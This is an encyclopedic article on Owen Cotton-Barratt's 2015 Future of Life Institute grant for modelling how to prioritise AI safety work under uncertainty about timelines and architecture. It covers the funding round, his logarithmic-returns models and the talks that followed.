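# Owen Cotton-Barratt's 2015 Future of Life Institute grant on decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety

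## The grant and what it promised, 2015

"Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety" was a research project on how to choose between kinds of AI safety work when nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive or what design it will have. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run organisation in Boston that tries to steer powerful technologies away from catastrophe, recommended a grant of $119,670 for the project to Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who had turned to studying priorities. In the slides of a later talk, also titled *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, Cotton-Barratt (2017) described the central question as what to work on, what portfolio of work to want, and how uncertainty affects the answer.

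Uncertainty about a fact is decision-relevant if learning the fact would change which work one should do. One such fact is whether human-level AI, meaning AI with roughly the general abilities of a person, is 5 or 50 years away. Cotton-Barratt's proposal abbreviates human-level AI to HLAI, and many other writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Estimates of when it will come are called timelines. They are most useful as probabilities spread over many years, because a single predicted date doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is.

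Cotton-Barratt held the grant at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in Oxford, where he was Director of Research. He also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a University of Oxford research centre that studied big questions about humanity's future. FHI closed in April 2024, as *The Misfit Prodigy* recounts. Hurford, Mecrow and Beard describe effective altruism, the movement CEA is named after, as being about figuring out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many of its members prioritize existential risks, which are dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and they count advanced AI among them.

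Cotton-Barratt came to this work from pure mathematics. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Owen Matthew Cotton-Barratt* lists a 2012 Oxford doctorate with a thesis in group theory, a branch of algebra. According to *Owen Cotton-Barratt*, a profile on an effective altruism website, he was also a research fellow at the University of Southampton, and his interests came to centre on methods for comparing different actions, including their long-term effects. The project closely matched those interests, as it tried to compare different kinds of safety work on one scale.

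### The funding round

The grant came out of a competition that FLI organised in about six months. From 2 to 5 January 2015, FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, attended by about 80 researchers, industry leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics, according to its year-end newsletter (Conn, 2015). The participants produced an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial, and a longer document on research priorities. Elon Musk then gave FLI $10 million for such research.

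The Future of Life Institute (FLI) planned to spend about $6 million of this in a first wave. Its call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), offered project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for up to three years, and larger grants for research centres. Reviewers were to rate proposals by expected positive impact per dollar. FLI expected about half the money to go to computer science and the rest to policy, law, ethics, economics and education.

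Max Tegmark, FLI's president, reported in *AI grant results* (2015) that about 300 applications had asked for about $100 million in total, far more than the budget. He wrote that reviewers had invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals by 17 May. A panel met in late June, and on 1 July FLI announced 37 winning teams, or about one applicant in eight.

By then the Open Philanthropy Project, which the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures had created, had joined as a second funder and added $1,186,000. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) gives the reasons. Musk had capped his contribution at $6 million, and staff who read the first-round applications concluded that promising proposals would otherwise go unfunded. He had also required FLI to spend $2 million a year for three years, which made it nearly impossible to use the whole budget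 if any of the winning projects lasted only one or two years. GiveWell did not name the projects that depended on the extra money, so it is unclear whether Cotton-Barratt's was one of them. It did disclose that Nick Beckstead, an analyst who took part in the decision, was a trustee of CEA and a research associate at FHI. The community was small, and the people deciding on grants often knew the applicants.

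The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has given different totals for the round, though the differences are too small to matter much here. Its July 2015 announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, gives "about $7 million", while a later summary page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million for the same 37 recipients. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives a total of $7.1 million, but the individual awards it lists add up to $6,704,830.

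Based on the listed amounts, Cotton-Barratt's $119,670 grant was slightly below the round's median of $125,000 and made up 1.8% of the money awarded. The average grant was higher, at about $181,200, largely because Nick Bostrom of FHI received $1.5 million for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI strategy. Without that award, the average was about $144,600.

The grant's size also matches FLI's advice to finalists. In an email that GiveWell reproduced, FLI told them to expect a much higher success rate for $250,000 projects than for $500,000 ones, and a significantly higher rate again for $100,000 projects. In a later review of the round, Open Philanthropy mentioned applicants' concern about the decision to lower the average grant to fund more projects. A budget of this size would probably pay for one researcher's time over a year or two, with some help, but not for a team.

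FLI's lists use the word "recommended" because FLI advised a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and the fund paid the grantees' institutions. Most of the 2015 payments were first instalments. Later ones depended on progress, and grantees had to send FLI an update each year.

Most of the other winners proposed to work on AI systems themselves, such as by verifying software, detecting when a learning system is about to fail, or inferring human preferences from behaviour. A few, like Cotton-Barratt, studied wider questions about AI. Seth Baum received $100,000 to model the steps by which people might build superintelligent AI, and Katja Grace received $49,310 for AI Impacts, a project on when human-level AI might come and whether progress might jump suddenly. Cotton-Barratt wanted to know which of all these kinds of work should get additional funding. GiveWell, one of the funders,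 wrote that it would be premature to be confident about which research directions would matter, and gave this as a reason for supporting a wide range of them.

### What Cotton-Barratt proposed

FLI asked finalists for a full budget and a detailed description of up to 15 pages, but it published only a summary for lay readers and a technical abstract, each meant to be no longer than 200 words. Both are on FLI's page for the grant, *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, and they give only an outline of what the grant promised. They include no dates or named publications, whereas Peter Asaro, who won a grant of similar size to study legal liability for AI, promised a book.

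Cotton-Barratt began the abstract by claiming that the most cost-effective work depends on three unknowns. One is when human-level AI will arrive. He wrote that direct work on safety is preferable if it comes soon, while theoretical work and "capability building" (developing the safety field's people, methods and institutions, not the power of AI systems) matter more if it is distant. Kumar (2016) illustrated this in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, a profile and interview for FLI. With five years to go, researchers should perhaps do only the most essential work, such as making AI systems more transparent, but with thirty they have time for more theory.

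The architecture of the first human-level system is also unknown, and safety methods often fit only one type of system. In Kumar's example, researchers might spend years making deep neural networks safe and transparent, only for human-level AI to emerge from a different design. The architecture is linked to the date, because a system built in five years is more likely to resemble present ones than a system built in fifty.

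The last unknown is whether much more powerful systems will soon replace the first human-level one. Cotton-Barratt did not explain in the abstract why this matters, but the likely reason is that it affects how long methods for controlling human-level systems will be useful, which would be decades if AI stayed at about that level for decades. If far more capable successors arrive within months, work fitted to the first system loses most of its value, unless it also helps people control those successors.

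He planned to use these unknowns to build a model of "marginal cost-effectiveness", meaning how much good an extra unit of money or labour would do, given what other people were already doing. One more person may do more good on a neglected problem than on a more important one that already has hundreds of people working on it. The model therefore had to include diminishing returns, the tendency of each extra unit of work on a problem to achieve less than the one before. It also had to allow for uncertainty about which scenario will happen and about whether work aimed at a scenario will succeed if that scenario does happen.

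A model of this kind is only as good as the numbers in it, and Cotton-Barratt called the estimation of parameters a major part of the project. He named three sources for them:

- For timelines, he would use probability distributions that other researchers had already published.
- For "near-sightedness", our poorer ability to tell what work will prove useful for a distant scenario than for a close one, he would do new research on historical cases, looking at what people had predicted about how to deal with challenges that were then still ahead of them.
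- For other quantities he would turn to expert elicitation, the structured questioning of specialists about the probabilities they assign.

The historical study was the most original of these. One could in principle collect old recommendations for dealing with some future problem, note how many years ahead each was made, and check how many turned out to help. How quickly usefulness fell as the number of years grew would be a measure of near-sightedness. But few cases are well documented, successful foresight is more likely to be remembered than failure, and it is debatable whether any past challenge resembles advanced AI closely enough to be informative. Expert elicitation has a different weakness, since the experts may be as near-sighted as everyone else.

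Cotton-Barratt then planned to combine the estimates into a joint probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of answers. One combination might be that human-level AI arrives within twenty years, has an architecture like today's, and is quickly superseded by more powerful systems. Separate estimates would not show how the answers depend on each other. Someone who treated the date and the architecture as independent would overestimate the chance of an early arrival with an unfamiliar design and underestimate the chance of an early arrival with a familiar one.

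For the final step, Cotton-Barratt promised in the abstract to recommend priorities to both the AI safety community and policymakers. The lay summary describes this step slightly differently, saying the project would work out what the community should fund and what it should ask policymakers to do.

### Work now or work later

The proposal's central difficulty is that there are good reasons for opposite courses of action. Cotton-Barratt opened the summary with a reason to look far ahead. He wrote that people would probably not have to deal with superintelligent AI for many years, and that he did not expect it to share the architectures of 2015. These were assumptions, made before the project had estimated anything. If they were right, much of the work on the systems of the time would be out of date before it was needed, and the safety community should build up its long-term abilities instead.

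He weighed this against two considerations that favour near-term work. The first is near-sightedness. He told Kumar that work aimed at distant scenarios could prove "completely confused" because the people doing it had the wrong kind of thing in mind. The second is who will be available to help. If human-level AI is five years away, only the few people now in the field can prepare for it. Later researchers, who will probably be more numerous, can do most of the work if it is fifty years away.

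Both considerations affect what Cotton-Barratt called leverage, which is how much a unit of work improves the outcome if a given scenario happens. An unlikely scenario can still deserve most of the effort if leverage over it is high enough. In an invented example, a year of near-term work removes three units of risk if human-level AI comes soon and none if it comes late, while a year of long-term work removes one unit if it comes late and none if it comes soon. Near-term work is then the better choice whenever the chance of an early arrival is above 25%. Funders who put that chance at 30% and 60% should therefore support the same work, while one who puts it at 20% should support different work, despite being closer to the 30% estimate. If near-term work removes only one and a half units, the threshold rises to 40%. An estimate of near-sightedness could therefore matter as much as a better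 forecast of the date.

The argument for leaving distant problems to later people is incomplete, because those people will need teachers, institutions and a body of theory, and some of these take decades to develop, however much money arrives later. Detailed engineering for a system that nobody can yet describe can wait, and probably should. But training researchers and laying theoretical foundations may have to start early, and Cotton-Barratt had this work in mind when he recommended theory and capability building for distant scenarios.

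A community can also divide its work among several scenarios, which is called the portfolio approach. In the invented example, each year of work achieved as much as the last, so it made sense to put all the effort into the better option. With diminishing returns, the first few people on a neglected scenario may achieve more than the hundredth person on a popular one, so dividing the work becomes sensible. Cotton-Barratt had already worked with a simple version of this choice in a 2015 report on allocating work across time, which distinguished "AI-soon", with human-level AI within 20 years, from "AI-later", with human-level AI 20 to 70 years away. The FLI project was supposed to go further by putting numerical estimates on the scenarios and on how well people can prepare for each.

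## The model behind the proposal, 2014 to 2015

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) is the closest thing to a first draft of the model that Cotton-Barratt promised FLI. In it, he argued that people who want to reduce existential risk should, other things being equal, work earlier and prioritise risks that might arrive early. He wrote the report for the Global Priorities Project, a small Oxford effort to compare the value of different causes. He released it on 20 February 2015 as FHI Technical Report 2015-2, more than four months before FLI announced its winners, so the grant did not pay for it. In the comments under his release post, *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a reader suggested that FLI could apply the argument when distributing Musk's money.

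The report builds on Cotton-Barratt's 2014 essays on how much extra work helps with a problem of unknown difficulty, and on a colleague's essay from the same year on when to do different kinds of work.

### Logarithmic returns

Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* is about problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to the nearest factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. Giving a laptop to every child, by contrast, would be expensive, but one could estimate the cost fairly well. As a rough test for such problems of unknown difficulty, he suggested that no tenfold range of difficulty should hold more than 30% of the probability.

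Cotton-Barratt treated such a problem as having a fixed difficulty, the amount of work needed to solve it completely, and assumed that any less work achieves nothing. Nobody knows the difficulty in advance, so the estimated chance of success rises gradually as work accumulates.

Suppose the difficulty is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between a and b. A difficulty of 10 to 100 units is then as likely as one of 100 to 1,000, although the higher range is ten times as wide. On a logarithmic scale the probability is spread evenly over a length of ln(b/a), and x units of work cover the part of it from a to x. This gives

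chance of success with x units = ln(x/a) / ln(b/a)

The slope of this curve is the extra chance from one more unit:

extra chance from one more unit = 1 / (x × ln(b/a))

Since ln(b/a) is fixed, the value of an extra unit is proportional to 1/x, which is what "logarithmic returns" means. If a is 10 researcher-years and b is 100,000, the chance of success is 25% after 100 researcher-years and 50% after 1,000, and each doubling adds about 7.5 percentage points. One more researcher-year adds about 0.11 points when the total is 100 and 0.011 points when it is 1,000.

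If a field has put in 1,000 researcher-years without success, the problem must take more than that, and the chance of solving it with the next researcher-year rises to about 0.022 percentage points. The formula becomes 1/(x × ln(b/x)), in which 1/x is still the main term. Cotton-Barratt got a similar answer from a Pareto distribution of difficulty, which has a long tail of very hard cases. The chance of success from the next unit of work is then α/x, where the constant α sets how quickly the tail thins out.

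The even spread is only an approximation, and Cotton-Barratt gave cases where it fails. If a task includes a routine part that must take 1,000 units, no one can finish it with fewer. If people already know a slow method that takes 100,000 units, the probability is concentrated at that point. The formula also depends on the assumption that a solution exists. When a reader asked how long one should expect to practise a levitation spell from Harry Potter before it worked, he replied that one should multiply the value of the work by the chance that the goal is possible.

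AI safety may also be a field of many problems with no single solution. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt argued that returns in such fields should also be roughly logarithmic. For example, a field might have about as many problems that take 10 to 100 units of resources as problems that take 100 to 1,000, with the hard ones no more beneficial on average than the easy ones. Researchers who start with the easiest problems would get about the same benefit from each group, but each group would take ten times the resources of the one before.

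He also tested what happens if researchers can't tell which problems are easy and work on all of them at once. With 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, the return on an extra unit of work after 1,000 units was about a quarter of the return after 200. The logarithmic rule's prediction of a fifth was fairly close. But he warned that the rule can fail near the beginning or end of a field, and AI safety in 2015 was near its beginning.

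### Ord's case for building first

The logarithmic rule describes how much extra work helps, but not when people should do it. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord distinguished object-level work, such as research on making a particular kind of AI safe, from meta-level work, which improves the whole effort by steering it, building skills or bringing in more people.

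Ord's main reason for delaying object-level work was near-sightedness, the difficulty of seeing in advance which work will be useful. Someone could spend a decade on the safety of self-improving AI and then learn that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the value it would have if done later.

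Meta-level work, by contrast, is more valuable when done early. A change of direction does more good the sooner it happens, and people have longer to use skills they learn early. Recruits can recruit others, so Ord thought that, until the supply of interested people began to run out, an early hour of movement building could well lead to a hundred hours of later work. Overall, he thought that using labour for growth or better direction could plausibly produce ten times as much value.

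He concluded that the next decade should have more meta-level work, with more of the object-level research left to later decades. For AI he relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a subgroup of leading researchers. Most of the risk therefore seemed to be 25 to 35 years away. He allowed for some early research, such as work to find out whether a risk was credible or to attract academics to the subject. He also noted that some research must go through many stages in sequence, which extra staff can't speed up much, though he was less sure how important this was.

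Within two days, a reader commented that AI arriving early could change the answer. If AI might come in 10 years or in 50, and most safety research will happen after the first 20, a person working now contributes a larger share of the total in the 10-year case. Cotton-Barratt's reply centred on this point. He accepted that Ord's considerations mostly favour early meta-level work, but argued that a plan suited to AI in 30 years would fail if AI came in 10, because the new recruits wouldn't be ready. He added that a catastrophe or some other unforeseen event might make long-term preparations useless anyway.

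### Two models of AI-soon and AI-later

To find out whether this larger share of the work could outweigh the lower probability of an early arrival, Cotton-Barratt compared one extra unit of work on each scenario. In his notation, S is the safety problem under AI-soon, the 20-year scenario, and L is the safety problem under AI-later. He left out arrivals more than 70 years away, on the grounds that current work probably matters less for them. He called one model the "direct value of work":

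v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

For either problem X, the terms are:

- v(X), the expected value of one more unit of work on X now.
- p(X), the probability that people will face X.
- n(X), the relevance of work done now compared with work done when AI is nearly here. Near-sightedness lowers it.
- r(X), the total work that X will receive before people need a solution, if X is the problem they face.

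The value of extra work is the probability of facing the problem times the chance that the extra work solves it. With logarithmic returns, that chance is proportional to n(X)/r(X), which is why r(L) is the numerator of the last ratio. The full formula has another ratio, for how many orders of magnitude each difficulty might span. Cotton-Barratt dropped this ratio because it is unlikely to be large. If one problem's difficulty spanned six orders of magnitude and the other's three, the ratio would be only 2.

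He also warned against using a simple average for r(X), because the formula depends on the average of 1/r(X). For example, if AI-soon were equally likely to receive 10 or 1,000 units of work, the right figure would be about 20, not the ordinary average of 505. The 10-unit case dominates because an extra unit is worth much more when there is little other work.

The direct-value model assumes that work today has no effect on how much other people do later, an assumption Cotton-Barratt thought was wrong. He had used a similar assumption in his 2014 series, where he noted that it could fail in either direction. Early work can draw money to a problem, or lead other funders to put in less because the best opportunities have gone.

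His growth model goes to the other extreme. Work on each problem grows exponentially because earlier work attracts it, so anyone who raises the total ever done by 1% keeps it 1% higher from then on. With logarithmic returns, 1% more work adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the total is 100 units or 100,000. The arrival date therefore drops out of the calculation, which leaves

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

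Here h(X) is the work people have already done on X. One more unit of work is a larger percentage of a small total, so the less studied problem benefits more.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of the four ratios from researchers at FHI, who discussed only the first ratio beforehand.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L), odds of AI-soon | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L), relevance of present work | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
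| r(L)/r(S), total work by the time it is needed | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| h(L)/h(S), work already done | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

Odds of 0.22 mean an 18% chance of AI-soon if AI arrives within 70 years, which looks low compared with today's timelines. With the medians, the direct-value model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on AI-soon is about three times as valuable as extra work on AI-later. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so extra work on AI-later is about one and a half times as valuable as extra work on AI-soon.

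Cotton-Barratt meant the two models to err in opposite directions. The direct-value model leaves out how early work can build up a field, which would add more value in the AI-later scenario because the field has longer to grow. The growth model overstates this effect, since real fields level off and much of their growth comes from outside events. He expected the truth to lie between the two. But the range from 0.66 to 3.3 includes 1, so the medians alone don't show which scenario should get the next unit of work.

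An invented example shows how much the best division of work depends on what later people do. A community has 10 units of work to divide between AI-soon, which has a 20% chance, and AI-later, which has an 80% chance. Returns are logarithmic, and near-sightedness is equal for both. If nobody else will ever work on either problem, the best division matches the odds, with 2 units for AI-soon and 8 for AI-later.

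Now suppose that other people will later spend 40 units on AI-later whatever the community does. The community should then put all 10 of its units into AI-soon. With that split, one more unit is worth 0.2/10 = 0.02 for AI-soon and 0.8/40 = 0.02 for AI-later, so moving work between them gains nothing. If other people will add only 20 units, the community should put 6 into AI-soon and 4 into AI-later.

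The later work might instead depend on the present work, as in the growth model. If each unit the community spends on AI-later attracts another four, the best division is again 2 and 8. Because returns are logarithmic, multiplying the AI-later spending by five adds the same amount to the chance of success however the community divides its budget.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

The few estimates came from people who worked at one institute. In the direct-value model, multiplying the lowest estimates gives 0.17 × 0.5 × 1.4, or about 0.12, which makes AI-later work about eight times as valuable as AI-soon work. Multiplying the highest gives 1.7 × 3 × 30, or 153, which makes AI-soon work 153 times as valuable. In the growth model, the ratio ranges from 0.17 to 17. These are outer limits, since it is unlikely that any one person gave all the lowest estimates or all the highest.

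A gentler test changes one ratio at a time and keeps the others at their medians. AI-soon then stays ahead in the direct-value model under every estimate except the lowest one for total work, 1.4, which lowers the result to 0.46. Even with the lowest odds of an early arrival, AI-soon is ahead by about 2.6 to 1. So with these researchers' estimates, the answer depended less on when human-level AI would arrive than on how much work other people would do before then. The growth model is less stable, because either of the two highest estimates of past work reverses its result.

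Of his four conclusions, Cotton-Barratt was most confident that the two kinds of work are of similar value, meaning that neither is better by several orders of magnitude. He therefore concluded that an unusually good opportunity in one scenario is often better than a typical opportunity in the other. He also concluded that AI-later work is useful mainly for attracting attention and further work, and that people should design it with this in mind.

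His conclusion in favour of more AI-soon work was weaker. He said the results were not conclusive and showed only that the neglect of AI-soon and the shorter time available might outweigh its lower probability. He also thought better estimates could be valuable, because replacing one person's numbers with another's might reverse the recommendation. The FLI proposal followed this up with a plan to estimate the parameters properly. By 2017 he was using a shorter formula, odds times leverage.

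Cotton-Barratt also had an argument for AI-soon work that did not depend on the models. People like close, concrete problems, which might lead them to do too much of this work, but they also hate to look silly. If the chance of AI-soon is 1%, then in most of the other 99% of cases it will seem afterwards that the chance was practically zero, and that anyone who spent twenty years preparing wasted their time. He guessed that the fear of looking silly was the stronger influence. He also worried about overcorrecting, since a large and confident AI-soon effort could discredit later warnings if AI did not arrive when predicted.

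The extra AI-soon work was less clearly defined. When a reader of the release post asked what it would be, Cotton-Barratt suggested studying the architectures most likely to produce AI, designing ways to contain AI systems, and collecting good data on human values. He admitted that all of these could prove useless. The ratio for near-sightedness is supposed to account for that risk, but the researchers had to estimate the ratio without an agreed list of the work.

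### If returns are not logarithmic

In the appendix, Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that the logarithmic assumption was "doing quite a bit of work" and that a different rate of diminishing returns could substantially change the conclusions, but he did not calculate the effect.

A later argument, which starts from opportunities to spend money rather than from the difficulty of problems as Cotton-Barratt's did, gives a reason to expect a different rate. Suppose the cost-effectiveness of these opportunities follows a Pareto distribution, with a few excellent ones and many poor ones, and funders take the best first. The amount they can spend before cost-effectiveness falls to q is then proportional to 1/q^α, where a higher α means that excellent opportunities are rarer. After x units of spending, the value of an extra unit is therefore proportional to 1/x^η, with η = 1/α.

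Logarithmic returns are the special case in which η is 1, where doubling total spending halves the value of an extra unit. If η is 0.5, total spending has to quadruple to have the same effect. This is consistent with Cotton-Barratt's own calculation with a Pareto distribution, because he applied the distribution to the difficulty of a single problem.

The change matters a lot for AI-soon, because its main advantage in the direct-value model is that it will receive a tenth as much work. With a general η, the medians give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10^η, which falls from 3.3 at η = 1 to about 1.04 at η = 0.5. AI-later is ahead when η is below about 0.48. In the invented example with 40 units still to come, AI-soon would get about 3 of the 10 units at η = 0.5 instead of all of them. The growth model would favour AI-later more strongly, because adding 1% to a large total would now do more good than adding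 1% to a small one.

The even spread behind logarithmic returns seems more suitable for research breakthroughs, where people may not know the difficulty to within a factor of ten. The case for the Pareto version is stronger in grantmaking, because a funder can nearly always find more mediocre projects, especially after announcing that funding is available. Some funders have since used logarithmic returns for grantmaking too. Cotton-Barratt's proposal covered extra resources of every kind, and a model that broad might need a different curve for each.

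## What the project produced, 2016 to 2018

FLI credits little work to the grant. On its page for Cotton-Barratt, Kumar listed one workshop and three research outlines, but no papers. The workshop, "Ethical AI", took place in Oxford on 8 June 2016. Cotton-Barratt presented new ideas there, and FLI reports that he had developed informal models of the parameters likely to matter most. He had also decided that the main model should separate scenarios where a single actor uses AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage from those where nobody does.

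A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that whoever has it can dominate everyone else. FLI doesn't give his reasons for adding it, but it plausibly affects which work is useful. If one company or government pulls far ahead, the outcome depends mostly on the leader's goals and how safe its system is, so helping the likely leaders is especially useful. If many actors have similar systems, agreements between them may matter more, because one developer's caution can't prevent the harm a careless developer might cause.

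Cotton-Barratt drafted the three outlines with Toby Ord and Andrew Snyder-Beattie for the Strategic AI Research Centre, the joint Oxford–Cambridge centre that had received FLI's largest grant. The centre planned to develop policies for governments and industry leaders, according to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*. One outline compared "multipolar" worlds, where several powers coexist, with "singleton" worlds, where one authority makes the most important decisions. Another covered the risks of different takeoff speeds, meaning how quickly AI might go from human level to far beyond it. The third compared the risks of different paths that AI research might take.

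These subjects are close to the unknowns in the proposal. Takeoff speed largely determines whether much more powerful systems will soon replace the first human-level one, and the path of research affects that first system's architecture. The outlines may therefore have helped define the model's scenarios, although FLI says their purpose was to structure the centre's research agenda and doesn't mention any probabilities in them. The Future of Humanity Institute left them out of its account of the centre's year in its *Annual Review 2016*.

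### The slides for FLI's grantees

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) invited its 37 grant recipients to a two-day workshop at Asilomar, California, in January 2017 to discuss their progress, according to its *2017 Annual Report*. Cotton-Barratt's slides, which share the grant's title, are undated, but FLI filed them under that month on its website, so he probably showed them at the workshop. He told the audience to expect a "focus on framing, not answers".

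Cotton-Barratt began with 15 questions about AI, in four groups:

- Timelines: when AGI will arrive, how fast or sudden progress will be, and how explosive an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving AI) could be.
- Development setting: how many major research groups there will be, whether industry, government or academia will build AGI, whether there will be arms races, how open development will be, and how far unreleased systems will be ahead of released ones.
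- Technology: what the first AGI will be based on, how transparent early systems will be, whether AI will change the world before AGI arrives, and how far AI systems will remain tools.
- Safety work: how much of it there will be, which problems people will work on, and what is most likely to cause a catastrophe.

The proposal had named only three unknowns. If each has two possible answers, a joint probability distribution over them has to cover eight combinations, compared with 32,768 for 15 such unknowns.

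Cotton-Barratt then asked which of these variables people should try to change. A good target passes three tests: people can significantly affect it, it significantly affects the chance of a good outcome, and they know which direction is better. He gave the amount of well-directed safety work as an example of a good target and timelines as an example of a bad one. He didn't write on the slides which test timelines fail. A small community may have little influence over them, and it may not be obvious that later is better. A delay gives safety researchers more time but could also let more competitors catch up.

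A variable can be a bad target and still be decision-relevant, as timelines are. Cotton-Barratt gave two reasons to prefer work on a particular scenario. One is that the scenario is likely, which might favour a focus on machine learning. The other is that people have high leverage over it, which might favour preparing for unexpectedly short timelines. He combined them in one formula:

ratio of value of work = (odds ratio) × (leverage ratio)

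Suppose there is a 10% chance that AGI comes soon and a 90% chance that it comes late. A year of work on the early scenario lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points if AGI comes soon, and a year on the late scenario lowers it by 0.02 points if AGI comes late. Multiplying the odds ratio (1/9) by the leverage ratio (15) shows that work on the early scenario is about 1.7 times as valuable, even though that scenario is much less likely.

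The medians in the 2015 report also give a leverage ratio of 15 under the direct-value model, which multiplies relevance (1.5) by the ratio of total work (10). Under the growth model the ratio is only 3, so with the same odds, work on the late scenario would be three times as valuable. The new formula is simpler and compatible with both models, but it reduces their disagreement to a single number that someone still has to estimate.

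### Four scenarios and a portfolio

Cotton-Barratt gave a talk titled *What does (and doesn't) AI mean for effective altruism?* at the Effective Altruism Global conference. A library catalogue dates it to 22 August 2017. He asked the audience to assume that the long-term future matters most, that AI might be the most transformative technology ever, that people can influence its development, and that it could plausibly arrive within a few decades. But he rejected the conclusion that everyone who accepts these claims should quit their job to work on AI safety.

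In the talk, Cotton-Barratt (2017) divided the possible arrival dates into four scenarios. He called them cartoons, giving only a couple of simplified facts about each, and added that the work suited to different scenarios overlaps a bit.

| Time until transformative AI | What is different | Work that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 years | People can already guess who the important actors will be, but there is no time for long training | Helping people who are already in a position to affect the outcome |
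| 10 to 25 years | People have time to build careers and academic fields | Developing ideas and networks, including with people who may become influential later |
| 25 to 60 years | Today's leading researchers may have retired, and their fields may have changed several times | Solid foundations for technical safety and for governance |
| Over 60 years | Prediction is very hard, and something else may transform society first | Broad institutions that help future people deal with whatever they face |

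The 2015 report had only two scenarios, divided at 20 years. The new division separates people in very different situations. A student who started a long course of training in 2017 might be too late if AI arrived in seven years, but could be an experienced researcher if it arrived in twenty. Cotton-Barratt also thought that leverage over short timelines varied more from person to person, because a few people could do something useful immediately while many others might have no meaningful way to help. An average leverage ratio for the whole community, like the one implied by the 2015 medians, doesn't show this variation.

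He considered several ways to choose among the scenarios. One was to do work that seems useful no matter when AI arrives. He thought this was a bad strategy because people often notice the best opportunities only when they have a concrete situation in mind. Someone who takes a ten-year timeline seriously might contact the people likely to be influential and ask what help they need, an idea that might not occur to someone preparing for AI "at some point".

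Another option, working on the most likely scenario, ignores leverage. Multiplying likelihood by leverage is better, and Cotton-Barratt thought it would in theory lead to the right division of work if everyone did it well and kept adjusting to what others did. But leverage changes as people take up the opportunities. In the example above, suppose 50 people already work on the early scenario and another 100 join them because work there is 1.7 times as valuable as work on the late scenario. With logarithmic returns, the value of adding one more person to the early scenario falls to a third of what it was, so work on the late scenario becomes about 1.8 times as valuable as work on the early one.

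Cotton-Barratt therefore recommended a portfolio approach. The community would work out an ideal division of effort by discussing how likely each scenario is, how much leverage people have over it, and how quickly returns diminish. Individuals would then look for where the actual division differs from the ideal, and choose work that suits their comparative advantage.

He explained comparative advantage with three characters from Harry Potter who have to do one task each. Hermione is the best at everything, but she can't do all three. He used invented numbers for two of the characters to show why the best person for a job shouldn't always do it. Hermione would achieve 10 units in policy work for short timelines and 9 in theoretical work for long ones, while Ron would achieve 7 and 2. The total is 12 if Hermione does the policy work and Ron does the theory, but 16 if they swap.

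The same reasoning applies across generations. Cotton-Barratt thought future people should usually solve the concrete problems of distant scenarios, because they will see those problems more clearly. People today have an advantage in building communities and institutions whose benefits compound. This is close to Ord's case for early meta-level work, but Cotton-Barratt applied it mainly to longer timelines.

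He thought most projects should focus on one main scenario while avoiding harm in the others. His example was a campaign announcing that AI will definitely arrive in five years. If it takes 25, many people will have stopped listening by year 15. He had a similar worry about work aimed at AI arriving soon in 2015.

The approach can also apply to other uncertainties, such as whether the main danger is accidents or people misusing AI, but Cotton-Barratt said that nobody could apply it to every question on his list. He gave no probabilities for the four scenarios and no estimates of leverage, so a listener could learn how to think about the portfolio but not how many people to assign to each scenario.

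He said he had been researching portfolios and action under uncertainty for "the past two or three years", which covers the period of the grant and possibly some time before it. He didn't mention the funding, but FLI refers to the talk in its interview about the grant, *Optimizing AI Safety Research*. The interview's page is dated September 2016, but the interview must be from the second half of 2017, because it describes a February 2017 post as from earlier that year.

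### Related work by Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues

In the same interview, FLI presented two pieces of work by colleagues at CEA alongside Cotton-Barratt's, but did not say that the grant had paid for either. One was Seb Farquhar's survey of spending on AI safety, which AI Impacts republished as *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Farquhar counted the budgets of organisations that explicitly tried to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. He estimated that they spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. In 2016 total spending doubled, but budgets for AI strategy grew by only about 20%.

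He suggested that strategy lagged because it is harder to specify what the work requires and to train people for it. One possible remedy was a master's or PhD course in AI strategy and policy. He also warned that money is an imperfect measure of effort. By his rough estimate, a researcher who moved from a poorly funded non-profit to OpenAI would add about ten times as much to total spending, even if their work stayed the same.

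A model of marginal value needs data like these, but Farquhar sorted spending by type of work, such as technical research or strategy, while Cotton-Barratt's models needed it sorted by scenario, such as early or late AI. A technical project might be useful in one scenario or both. Farquhar didn't mention the grant or include Cotton-Barratt among the people he thanked.

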